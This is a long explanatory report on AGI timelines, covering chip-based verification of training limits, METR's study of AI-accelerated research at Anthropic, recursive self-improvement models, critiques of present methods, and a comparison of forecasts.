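- Governments track advanced chips from the factory, so that inspectors know who owns them and where they are.
- Each chip occasionally saves a record of the model it is training.
- Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and compare the records with the developer's account of its training runs.

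If a company diverts 1% of its chips to a forbidden run, inspectors need to check only 300 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, since the chance of missing them all is 0.99^300, or about 5%. This holds however many chips the company owns, but only if it can't swap chips before the inspection, falsify their records or keep unregistered chips elsewhere.

Better training methods would gradually weaken such an agreement. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, then after three years a run that now needs 145,000 chips would need about 5,400. The limit would have to fall over time, and inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller data centres. They would also have trouble telling training from ordinary use, especially if a permitted model was doing research on its successor. The New Indian Express compares this with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests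 in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which were much harder to detect.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested perplexity as a shared measure of progress (Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key to coordinating an AI slowdown*). Perplexity is e raised to the power of the training loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Under the corrected scaling formula, Chinchilla's would be about 7.2. OpenAI has published its models' improvement on this measure and asked others to do the same. Companies could compare results on the same secret text without revealing their methods. But perplexity wouldn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which account for much of the progress since 2024, so a company could obey a limit on perplexity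 and still advance quickly.

Counting chips is therefore the more promising basis for a binding limit. Inspectors can track advanced chips because so few factories make them, using machines from one company and memory from three. This concentration also means that a war over Taiwan could set back every developer. Governments are now paying for factories in more countries, and China is trying to build the whole supply chain at home. If they succeed, AI progress will be harder to stop through an unplanned disruption or slow through an agreement, and a limit negotiated in the 2030s would depend far more on China's cooperation than one negotiated in 2027.

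## Whether AI-assisted research lets one company pull away

The earlier estimates of the replacement delay assume that the leading developers improve at similar speeds. Those estimates would be far too low if one company used its AI to speed up its research and its rivals couldn't keep up. A lead of a few weeks could then grow to a year, and that company's exit would make a large difference to when AGI arrives.

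Such a lead would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems and each generation speeds up the next. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines the term more strictly, as a system designing and developing its successor without human involvement. Anthropic says it hasn't reached that point. But a lead could grow without full autonomy if each new model makes the company's researchers faster.

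### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for AI dramatically speeding up progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that this has two parts. Capabilities must be advancing, or Anthropic must expect them to advance, twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. AI's help must also be a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and it invited METR to examine that claim, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

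METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists what METR's staff could see, including test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews with key employees. Anthropic refused a few requests that it considered too sensitive. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

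METR's main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). From all its evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

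The estimate includes three internal models that finished training between July and October. A slightly earlier estimate of 1.7, which Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model, excluded them (Infobae). METR also tried other statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks and dropped some models, and almost all the resulting estimates were near two.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the company is moving at twice its old pace, then without AI it would be moving at about 1.2 times the old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up, but METR doesn't think they explain why it has lasted.

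The timing fits, because the change began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Zvi notes in *Claude Mythos #3* that Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the advances behind Mythos and credited those advances to human research. If the 80% estimate is right, AI's share must have grown quickly during 2026.

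### Whether Anthropic was only catching up

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the test scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than Anthropic's earlier models, and a larger run usually gives a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic didn't redact. METR also has an advantage over Ord because it had access to the training records, but outsiders can't check how it used them.

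Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past. For example, suppose that Anthropic's score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, while the best scores in the industry have been rising by 15. Anthropic's new pace is then 1.9 times its old pace, but only about 1.3 times the industry's.

Rodriguez reports that METR gives two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic may have started behind its rivals and caught up, in which case its earlier pace was unusually slow and part of the speed-up will now disappear. Or its rivals may have tuned their models to the tests more than Anthropic did. Their scores would then have risen faster than their real abilities, and the comparison with them would understate Anthropic's speed-up.

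Naam favoured the first explanation in April, when he found that Mythos had taken Anthropic from well below OpenAI to narrowly ahead. Zvi replied that if Claude models usually do badly on this index and then stop doing badly, something has still changed. More recent evidence somewhat supports Zvi. Anthropic had reached the front by June, and a company that was only catching up should have slowed down by then, but adding the three models it trained afterwards raised the estimated speed-up.

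### What the redactions do to the evidence

Anthropic cut most of the strongest evidence from METR's report of about 100 pages, but METR could still publish its conclusions and say which of them depended on the missing material. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the removed details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", but accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

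Outsiders can partly check the speed-up. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tried with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate or the finding that no obvious bottleneck lies ahead, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind both. Publishing everything might not settle these questions, since METR's and Anthropic's researchers are unsure how to interpret the data they have.

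METR's judgement still deserves some weight. According to Zvi, its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. METR also says that the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. The 80% figure is less reliable than the doubling, because it requires guessing how fast Anthropic would have gone without AI.

If a written description would help rivals go faster, as McCandlish's explanation suggests, part of Anthropic's advantage is knowing how to use AI in research, not just having better models or more chips. Secrecy may not preserve that advantage for long, since rivals needed only months to build their own reasoning models.

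### How companies measure AI's share of research

Anthropic publishes its own measure of how much research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at that level in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction, and nothing was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

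Extending this trend, Todd expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and thinks the research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of that year. That is a lot to infer from six months of ratings. Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work.

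Staff give much higher estimates. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median respondent thought Mythos Preview had multiplied their output by four, although Anthropic considers the real figure a little lower (The Decoder). By October, people using the best internal model estimated a gain of about 12 times, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that the fourfold figure, taken literally, would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings. Redwood thought this very unlikely.

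METR treats the 12-fold figure as very weak evidence, because it comes from informal polls that staff answered with little effort, and because one person's gain isn't the whole company's. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. People METR (2026) surveyed in the spring said AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times.

Counting code avoids asking people for their opinions, but it is an imperfect measure of productivity. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before coding agents. The company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) argues that the increase still implies researchers were getting more than twice as much done. He assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues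 at METR disagree with his conclusion.

METR had criticized Anthropic's use of such evidence before. Its review of the company's February risk report (METR, 2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The staff survey was too small and too crudely worded, and the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR's November study suggests that this possibility was real. By then, METR's calculation from Anthropic's private numbers came to 1.97, and the data were too uncertain to distinguish that from the threshold of 2 that Anthropic claimed to be below.

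Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. It had planned to have security by this point that would make its models much harder to steal, which would also help keep their benefit inside the company.

### When each gain produces the next one

AI can speed up research a great deal without starting a loop that sustains itself. Suppose each generation of models is an equal step in capability. Each one makes research f times as fast, but the next step needs d times as much research because people have already found the easier ideas. Then

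time for the next generation = time for this generation × d / f

If the first generation takes six months, with f at 1.5 and d at 1.2, each generation takes 80% as long as the one before (6 months, then 4.8, then 3.8). The total time never exceeds 30 months, however many generations follow, so progress would become explosive unless something else stopped it. With the two values swapped, each generation takes 25% longer than the last (6 months, then 7.5, then 9.4), so progress slows down even though AI helps more every time.

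Limited computing power can slow the loop even when f is larger than d. A 2025 paper from Forethought, a nonprofit research group, identified two ways this could happen. A company with a fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and training each new generation could take months. If two of the original six months go on a training run that AI can't shorten, even infinitely fast researchers couldn't produce a new generation in less than two months, so progress would never exceed three times its original pace. Amodei wants a delay of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next, which would limit the loop in the same way.

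The Forethought paper points out that these limits can loosen, because better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient. So the two months may not be fixed. But someone still has to find those improvements, and that may become harder.

Before METR's study, estimates of the possible speed-up ranged widely. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cited interviews in which AI researchers suggested that automation could make progress two to 20 times as fast. Tom Davidson of Forethought suggested that capabilities might rise a thousandfold in a year. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop where experts couldn't agree on how likely such scenarios were.

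*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper by nine economists, two of them at METR, uses simple models of how AI could speed up AI research. Its aim is to learn whether capabilities are likely to accelerate (METR, 2026). Such models can identify the conditions for a self-sustaining loop, but whether Anthropic meets them depends on how quickly its AI improves its research and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The best evidence on both is probably in the non-public parts of METR's report.

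### Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the unredacted report. She argues that AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two.

Cotra starts by noting that progress comes from greater training compute as well as better methods. On the figures used earlier, compute grows fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 15-fold. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, or 225-fold growth. If compute still grows fivefold, better methods have to supply the other 45-fold, which means improving about three and a half times as fast as before. Cotra's own assumptions give 2.5 to 3 times, and she uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

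Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and experimental compute matter equally, so four times the labour with the same compute only doubles the rate at which new methods appear. The labour speed-up is therefore the square of the range above, or 4 to 9 times. Because the easier ideas have already been found, she thinks the speed-up may need to be about 10 times today just to maintain the faster pace. Each researcher would then do ten days of work in a day, which is more useful than hiring nine colleagues who would have to coordinate.

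Cotra notes that this is close to the 12-fold gain that staff reported. It is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's automation index. Suppose AI instantly did the 26% of work that it leads, researchers did another 64% three times as fast, and the last 10% took as long as before. The work would then take 31% of the original time, a speedup of about 3.2 times. Under Cotra's formula and the growth rates above, that would make overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast, the bottom of METR's range. This is a reason to doubt that Anthropic's researchers are working ten times as fast, though not a refutation, because the index may not weight work by the time it takes and Anthropic has trained better models since August.

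Cotra argues that if better AI keeps making researchers faster, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In Rodriguez's simple version of this compounding, Anthropic has just made two years of progress in one year. The next two years of progress might take six months, the two after that three months, and the next two six weeks. However many times the interval halves, the total stays below 12 months. Anthropic would make eight more years of progress, measured at its old rate, in a little over 11 months.

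The main problem with this extrapolation is that it infers further doublings from a single one. A company that switched to twice its old speed in October 2025 and stayed there would also have made two years of progress in a year. METR did see signs that some rates had increased recently and can't rule out much faster progress within six months. But Cotra's own reasoning suggests caution, because AI has to keep making researchers more productive just to stop the pace from falling back.

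The gains might also stop at work that machines can't check. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and its own tests found that models were poor at designing new evaluations. As AI takes over more of the coding, people's judgement about what to try could become the slowest part of research. But test scores may miss important gains. METR notes that improvement in AI's mathematics scores hasn't sped up much, even though models have recently helped with problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

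METR's finding has led several forecasters to expect superintelligence sooner, and it makes a year of very fast progress more plausible. A second doubling in 2027 would be much stronger evidence for Cotra's extrapolation than the first was.

### How a lead would grow

The lead depends on the difference between the leader's pace and its rivals'. We can measure it in months of progress at the old pace:

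new lead = old lead + (leader's pace − rivals' pace) × months elapsed

Suppose the leader is 2 months ahead and doubles its pace, while its rivals continue as before. After a year, it has made 24 months of progress and they have made 12, so it is 14 months ahead. If the rivals instead speed up to 1.5 times the old pace, they make 18 months of progress, and the leader is 8 months ahead.

| Leader's pace | Rivals' pace | Lead after a year, in months of old-pace progress | Months rivals need to reach the leader's level |
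|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 20 | 13.3 |

The times in the last column are shorter when rivals have also sped up, because they then make the same progress in less time. If the leader would have reached AGI at the end of that year, and its exit doesn't change its rivals' pace, the last column also shows the replacement delay. When everyone doubles their speed, the delay falls from two months to one. AI-assisted research can therefore make one company matter much more or slightly less, depending on whether its rivals get the same benefit.

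Rivals might speed up only after reaching the level at which the leader sped up. If the leader doubled its pace there, a rival two months behind would reach that level two months later, when the leader was four months of progress ahead. If the rival then doubled its pace too, it would stay two months behind on the calendar and four months behind in progress, so losing the leader would cause no more delay than before. But if progress kept accelerating, a two-month lead would amount to far more progress. At Rodriguez's rate of two years of progress in six weeks, it would amount to more than two and a half years.

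A company also loses more progress by pausing when research moves faster. If the pace has doubled, a company that halts for six weeks gives up progress that used to take three months. Anthropic probably loses less than that by delaying its next pretraining run until January, since its smaller experiments have continued.

### Whether rivals are speeding up too

METR's study covers only Anthropic, so there is much less evidence about its rivals. OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, The Indian Express reports. Its agents' success rate on two- to four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October. But OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 1.1 times the industry's usual pace. This is weak evidence because the two versions may use different tests, but OpenAI's pace doesn't appear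 to have doubled.

The evidence about Google comes mostly from its releases. It has put out four frontier models since mid-October, and Gemini 4 Carbon beat its competitors on a test of business workflows. Google is clearly keeping up, but these releases aren't enough to calculate how much AI has sped up its research.

Public scores offer one test of whether Anthropic has already pulled away. If it had been level with its rivals in October 2025 and had then improved twice as fast, it would have been about 12 months of progress ahead a year later, or about 14 points on Epoch's index. But in November, the top two models on the index were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and neither led on everything.

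Anthropic's late start could explain part of the missing lead, and faster progress at its rivals some of the rest. Anthropic may also have a larger lead in unreleased models. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi, points out that companies use stronger models internally than they sell, and run them with vastly more computing power. But OpenAI and Google have unreleased models too, and nobody has compared all three companies' best ones.

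McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of how quickly it is progressing. The company has also urged other developers to release figures like those in its automation index. Nobody could use such figures to rank the companies without a common method, but the figures would make it easier to tell whether AI had taken over a similar share of the work at OpenAI and Google.

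## Whether present methods lead to AGI

Faster research brings AGI closer only if researchers are working on methods that can produce it. The leading developers mostly use the same methods: pretraining, reinforcement learning and long reasoning before each answer. If these methods can't produce AGI, they will fail for every developer that relies on them. For example, if the methods have a 60% chance of producing AGI, ten companies that rely on them have at most a 60% chance between them, however easily one company could replace another.

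### LeCun and the physical world

Yann LeCun, who pioneered the neural networks behind modern image recognition, considers language models useful but doesn't think they will reach real intelligence. His reason is that they learn from sequences of symbols, and most knowledge of the physical world isn't in text. He left Meta to found a company called AMI, which raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

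He supports this with a calculation reported in Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*. A large language model might train on 20 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes at three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and in that time the child's eyes have sent the brain roughly 100 terabytes, at 2 megabytes a second.

The calculation shows that vision supplies a lot of data, but not that intelligence depends on that data. People who are blind from birth receive almost none of it but can reason as well as anyone else.

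AMI is building world models, which learn to predict what will happen next, including the results of an AI system's actions. A robot with a good world model could plan by comparing the predicted outcomes of several actions. LeCun's designs predict a summary of the next scene instead of every pixel, because details such as the movement of each leaf are unpredictable and rarely matter.

Some of LeCun's earlier predictions about language models have failed. In January 2022, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text wouldn't learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by the following year. In 2023, he argued that if each token has a chance e of taking an answer irreversibly off course, then

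P(an answer of n tokens is correct) = (1 − e)^n

Reasoning models often write 10,000 tokens to answer a question, and they usually do better for writing that much. They can notice a mistake and go back to fix it, so one wrong token doesn't have to ruin the answer. If it did, and each token had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, an answer of that length would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts.

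LeCun's latest version of the argument is narrower. IT之家's *“AI 教父”杨立昆* reports that, speaking in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he accepted that language models are excellent at programming and mathematics. But he said there are no robots that can do a task without training for it, and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. The teenager also has more than 15 years' experience of the world. The evidence on robots and cars still favours him, but most definitions of AGI concern cognitive tasks, so AI could meet them while robots remained clumsy.

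LeCun also rejects AGI as a goal. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that human intelligence isn't general. People are good at tasks that mattered for survival, and even Magnus Carlsen is poor at chess compared with a computer. The paper proposes building systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and measuring progress by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. That goal is more demanding than most definitions of AGI, so the paper gives no reason to expect AI to stay below human level.

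### Marcus and reliability

Gary Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks often fail on cases unlike those they trained on. In a 2022 essay, he added that more data and computing power wouldn't fix this. His examples in an October 2025 lecture, quoted in R&D World, include image generators that draw five hands when asked for three. He prefers hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and specialized systems such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of molecules.

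Marcus predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint people, and it disappointed many. But it set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the frontier has kept rising since. His complaint about reliability has held up better, because OpenAI's agents still can't reliably finish even short research tasks.

In the March 2026 post *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus treats a remark by Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a change of mind. Altman had said he would bet that researchers can find another architecture as big an improvement as the transformer was over its predecessor. The headline goes further than the quotation, since Altman did not say that AGI depends on finding such an architecture.

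Marcus also writes that scaling was never going to lead to AGI, "and it hasn't." Nobody has tested that claim cleanly, because after 2024 developers combined scaling with new kinds of training.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has praised Marcus's criticism of language models. Both think these models aren't enough, but they would replace them with very different things. Marcus favors symbols and rules, while Sutton wants AI to learn from its own experience. Sutton is best known for arguing that general methods which exploit computing power beat systems with human knowledge built in.

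### Chollet's tests

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, distinguishes skill from intelligence. In 2019, he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. On this view, a program that masters chess after millions of games may be less intelligent than a child who picks up an unfamiliar game in ten minutes.

His first test, ARC-AGI-1, gives the solver a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the third version of the test, reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. It also reports that language models grew enormously over the next four years but did little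 better, as Chollet had expected, and that OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, then made rapid progress. *PotARCin* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-1 as nearly saturated.

Chollet was right that bigger pretrained models wouldn't be enough on their own. The ARC Prize paper says that models without extended reasoning still did poorly on the first test in March 2026. But the same companies solved the problem within about two years of the first reasoning models by adding to what they had.

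ARC Prize suspects that some of the later gains came from practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent millions of these puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's usual code for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. This strongly suggests that the model had seen ARC data in training, though Google may not have intended it.

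The third version should be harder to prepare for. Its designers considered two games too similar if a single program that solved both was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), published before the games came out, said that success would require new capabilities, including exploration, planning, memory and the ability to work out a goal. The best score by a frontier model then rose from under 1% in March to 62.7% in September.

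Either AI systems gained those capabilities within six months or the games didn't require them. Both possibilities weaken the case that present methods are stuck. The software around the model also mattered a great deal. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its hidden reasoning between moves, so part of the apparent gap in its intelligence came from losing that reasoning.

Even a perfect score wouldn't fully answer Chollet, because the test measures efficiency by the number of moves. A model loses no points for using more computing power or for practising beforehand. An efficient learner and a heavily practised one could get the same score, although the first would be more intelligent by his definition.

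Chollet's definition has stayed the same since 2019, but the list of things that AI supposedly can't do has changed with each test. ARC Prize acknowledges this in its paper, which calls the gap between AI and humans "definitionally a moving target". That is a sensible way to design tests, but it means a newer, harder test isn't evidence that progress will stop. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises another concern, that the definition could become so tied to one class of puzzle that the tests measure aptitude for those puzzles.

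The ARC Prize paper makes the strongest surviving form of the objection, which is that reasoning models can automate work only where the underlying model has enough knowledge of the subject and answers can be checked exactly. METR's November results fit this pattern, because models did well on checkable tasks but designed no useful new evaluations. If the pattern continues, AI could become superhuman at mathematics and programming and still fall short of AGI.

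### Learning after training ends

People in a new job keep improving for months and remember what they have learned. A language model's parameters normally stop changing when its developer finishes training it. The model can still learn from the text of a conversation, but it keeps nothing from it unless software saves notes. With continual learning, the model itself would keep improving from experience.

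It is difficult to make a model that keeps learning after deployment, because a network uses the same parameters for many skills, and training it on a new task can damage its performance on old ones. Models also tend to need many examples where a person needs a few. Offering such a model commercially would be difficult too. If it learned separately from each customer, the developer would have to store many versions, and any of them could become unsafe as it learned.

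Bouchard (2025) makes the strongest claim on this question in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*. The paper defines general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly and efficiently. On this view, a system that acquires a huge number of skills slowly doesn't have general intelligence, and making it bigger won't help.

The objection implies that models will get better at fixed tests but not at improving through practice. So far this prediction looks right. In Epoch AI's board game experiment, models showed little sign of learning from earlier games. The ARC scores don't contradict the prediction. *PotARCin* explains that Chollet's "skill acquisition" means working out a rule within one task and doesn't cover longer-term learning.

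Each model is fixed once released, but developers can partly make up for this. Models can consult longer records of past work, and companies can train new models on what their users do. The leading companies release new models so often that their products keep improving. A new general model still won't have learned how one particular hospital runs its wards. Detailed notes might cover much of that, though nobody knows how much notes can cover in general.

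According to the reading notes *AI Scaling Limits and the Research Paradigm*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected in December 2025 that continual learning would improve gradually, much as models' ability to learn from a prompt did, rather than arrive in one breakthrough. If so, rivals would have time to copy each step, and continual learning would not depend on any one company.

### The AAAI survey

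People who doubt present methods often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), in which 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Not everyone answered every part, and only slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, for example, so the 76% may represent far fewer than 475 people.

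The question is also dated. AAAI's panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new and "scaling up current AI approaches" could easily mean building larger chatbots. Someone who thought larger chatbots wouldn't lead to AGI might be more optimistic about systems that reason for hours, use tools and train on millions of checkable tasks, or might count all of that as scaling and give the same answer today.

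The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the panel's list of weaknesses included poor long-term planning, no continual learning and no structured memory of past events. Models now plan much better, but they still lack continual learning.

The survey's most important limitation is that it didn't ask who would find whatever is missing. A respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect OpenAI or Google to find the missing piece within a few years. The result is good evidence that most of these researchers thought AGI needed new ideas, but it provides little evidence about whether AGI depends on any one company.

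### What the replies support

One reply is that AI systems keep overcoming supposed barriers. The record is impressive, but it partly reflects which weaknesses someone turned into a test. Once a test has checkable answers, developers can train on similar problems. The remaining barriers include household robotics, learning on the job and judging research ideas, all of which are harder to score. This reply mainly supports early arrival, because it shows that critics have underestimated the speed of progress.

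Another reply is that "present methods" keep expanding to include new ideas, as they did with long reasoning. If the term is used that loosely, the claim that present methods lead to AGI can't be wrong, because any method that works becomes a present method. Whether one company is replaceable depends on whether several developers can adopt the next idea, whatever it is called. Several did adopt long reasoning, which supports the view that AGI will arrive regardless of any one company but doesn't help predict when.

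Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs an advance as big as the transformer, or even as big as deep learning. He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a years will probably last about as long again. One version of the rule is

P(the wait exceeds t more years) = a / (a + t)

The transformer dates from 2017, so a is nine. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which makes a 16.

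| Size of the advance needed | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| As big as the transformer | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| As big as deep learning | about 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander emphasizes the first column, which shows that needing a new paradigm doesn't mean AGI is far off. But the last column of the same estimate gives a one-in-four chance of waiting more than 25 years. His list of milestones includes a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 and modern deep learning. He expects shorter waits now because the field has far more researchers and AI can increasingly help them. That is plausible but hard to quantify.

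He also expects developers to recover quickly if scaling stalls. They would spend a few months trying ideas they already have, then give the best one all the computing power built for language models. This prediction assumes that one of those ideas works and that investors are patient. The AAAI report describes several "winters" that AI went through after researchers promised too much. A stall would probably cut funding again, though today's companies have billions of dollars in revenue that earlier ones lacked.

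AGI is more likely to arrive early if a new paradigm could be found soon, and more likely to arrive regardless of any one company if rivals would copy that paradigm quickly. There is better evidence for quick copying. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning models about four months after learning that the approach worked, but there is no similar record of how long it takes to find an unknown idea.

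### Whether other research bets are a hedge

A different approach matters most if the main one fails. If language models have a 60% chance of reaching AGI, and other approaches would have a 25% chance of succeeding where they failed, the total chance of reaching AGI rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70%. Adding another company that trains language models wouldn't raise that chance.

Several such programmes exist. AMI and Google DeepMind are working on world models. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, now runs Safe Superintelligence, which says it will release no products until it has built a safe superintelligence. According to the reading notes on scaling, he said in his interview with Patel that 100 times as much computing power would help but wouldn't transform what AI can do.

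These companies have far less money than the leaders. AMI's reported $1 billion is about 0.14% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned in capital spending for 2026. Whether that matters depends on how much computing power the missing idea needs. A comment on *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 3×10^23 operations in a lifetime, and that this much computing costs about $200,000. AMI could afford 5,000 experiments of that size if it spent everything on them. If the new approach needed a training run as large as Grok 4's, which used more than 1,600 times as much computing, AMI would soon need a richer partner.

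Alternatives to present methods provide a limited hedge. Alexander points out that leading developers have little reason to risk trying a new paradigm while the current one still works. The alternatives also depend on many of the same chips and investors, so a war over Taiwan or a funding crash could stop work on them too.

If AGI requires an idea that present methods lack, one company could matter more. If AMI alone found that idea but closed before demonstrating a working system, AGI could be delayed by years, because its rivals wouldn't know what to copy. After a demonstration, Google or OpenAI could probably build their own within months.

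## When forecasters expect AGI, and why they differ

Forecasts that people still cite in late 2026 put AGI, or something like it, anywhere from 2027 to the 2090s. Part of that range comes from real disagreement, including over whether AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet. Much of the rest comes from forecasters answering different questions.

The forecasts with the earliest dates are recent. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 and gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Articles written before the update cite a later forecast from Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, who had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher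 before 2029.

Six days after the update, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, told Patel there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind was more doubtful in a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel hosted (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Patel predicts that by 2030 AI will be "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" (quoted in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*). Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, reportedly gives a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028.

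Surveys give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports results from April and May 2026 for AI experts and for superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. AI Impacts published its latest survey of AI researchers in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The figures for Metaculus, a public forecasting site, are from 26 July 2026.

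| Forecaster | Milestone | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers so good that a company would rather have them alone than the best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Apparently the same | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | Developers don't slow down | About 1 in 3 within a year |
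| Legg (reported) | AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | None reported | 65% before 2028 |
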